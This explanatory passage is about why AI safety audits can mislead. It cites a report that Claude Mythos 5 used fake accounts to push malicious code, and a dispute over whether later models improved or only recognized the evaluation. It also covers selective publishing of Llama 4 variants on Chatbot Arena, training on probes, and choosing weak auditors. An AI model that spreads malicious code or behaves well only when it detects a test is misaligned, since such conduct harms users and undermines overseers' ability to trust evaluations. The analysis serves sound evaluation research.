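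Reproducing an audit cannot show what a model would have done if it had not recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the hacking incident, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, which may be improved training or awareness of the evaluation. Rerunning the same test would probably reproduce the better behavior either way.

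A developer can also game an audit without touching the probes, by publishing only the best of many results, as in the earlier pass-mark example. In one documented case, 27 private Llama 4 variants competed on Chatbot Arena, which rates models in Elo points, and only the top scorer became public. Messing estimated the gain from testing that many variants. With one grader and one wording of its instructions, the expected gain was 56 points. Averaging over three graders and five wordings cut it by about 43%, to 32 points. Averaging over only the graders or only the wordings left a gain of 46 points.

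Much of the remaining 32 points came from the small sample, a median of 163 matches per model. Messing projects that with 3,464 votes per model, the gain would be 41 points for the single configuration and 7 for the average, an 83% reduction. These figures come from pairwise comparisons of answers, so an auditor would need variance components from audits to estimate the reduction in an audit.

Averaging over configurations does not correct for a target that has trained on the probes, because every grader will score it well. Nor does averaging prevent a developer from picking a weak auditor that puts little pressure on the target and reporting a reassuring score. If the developer names the auditor and releases the scenarios, an independent reviewer can rerun them with a stronger auditor and publish the result.
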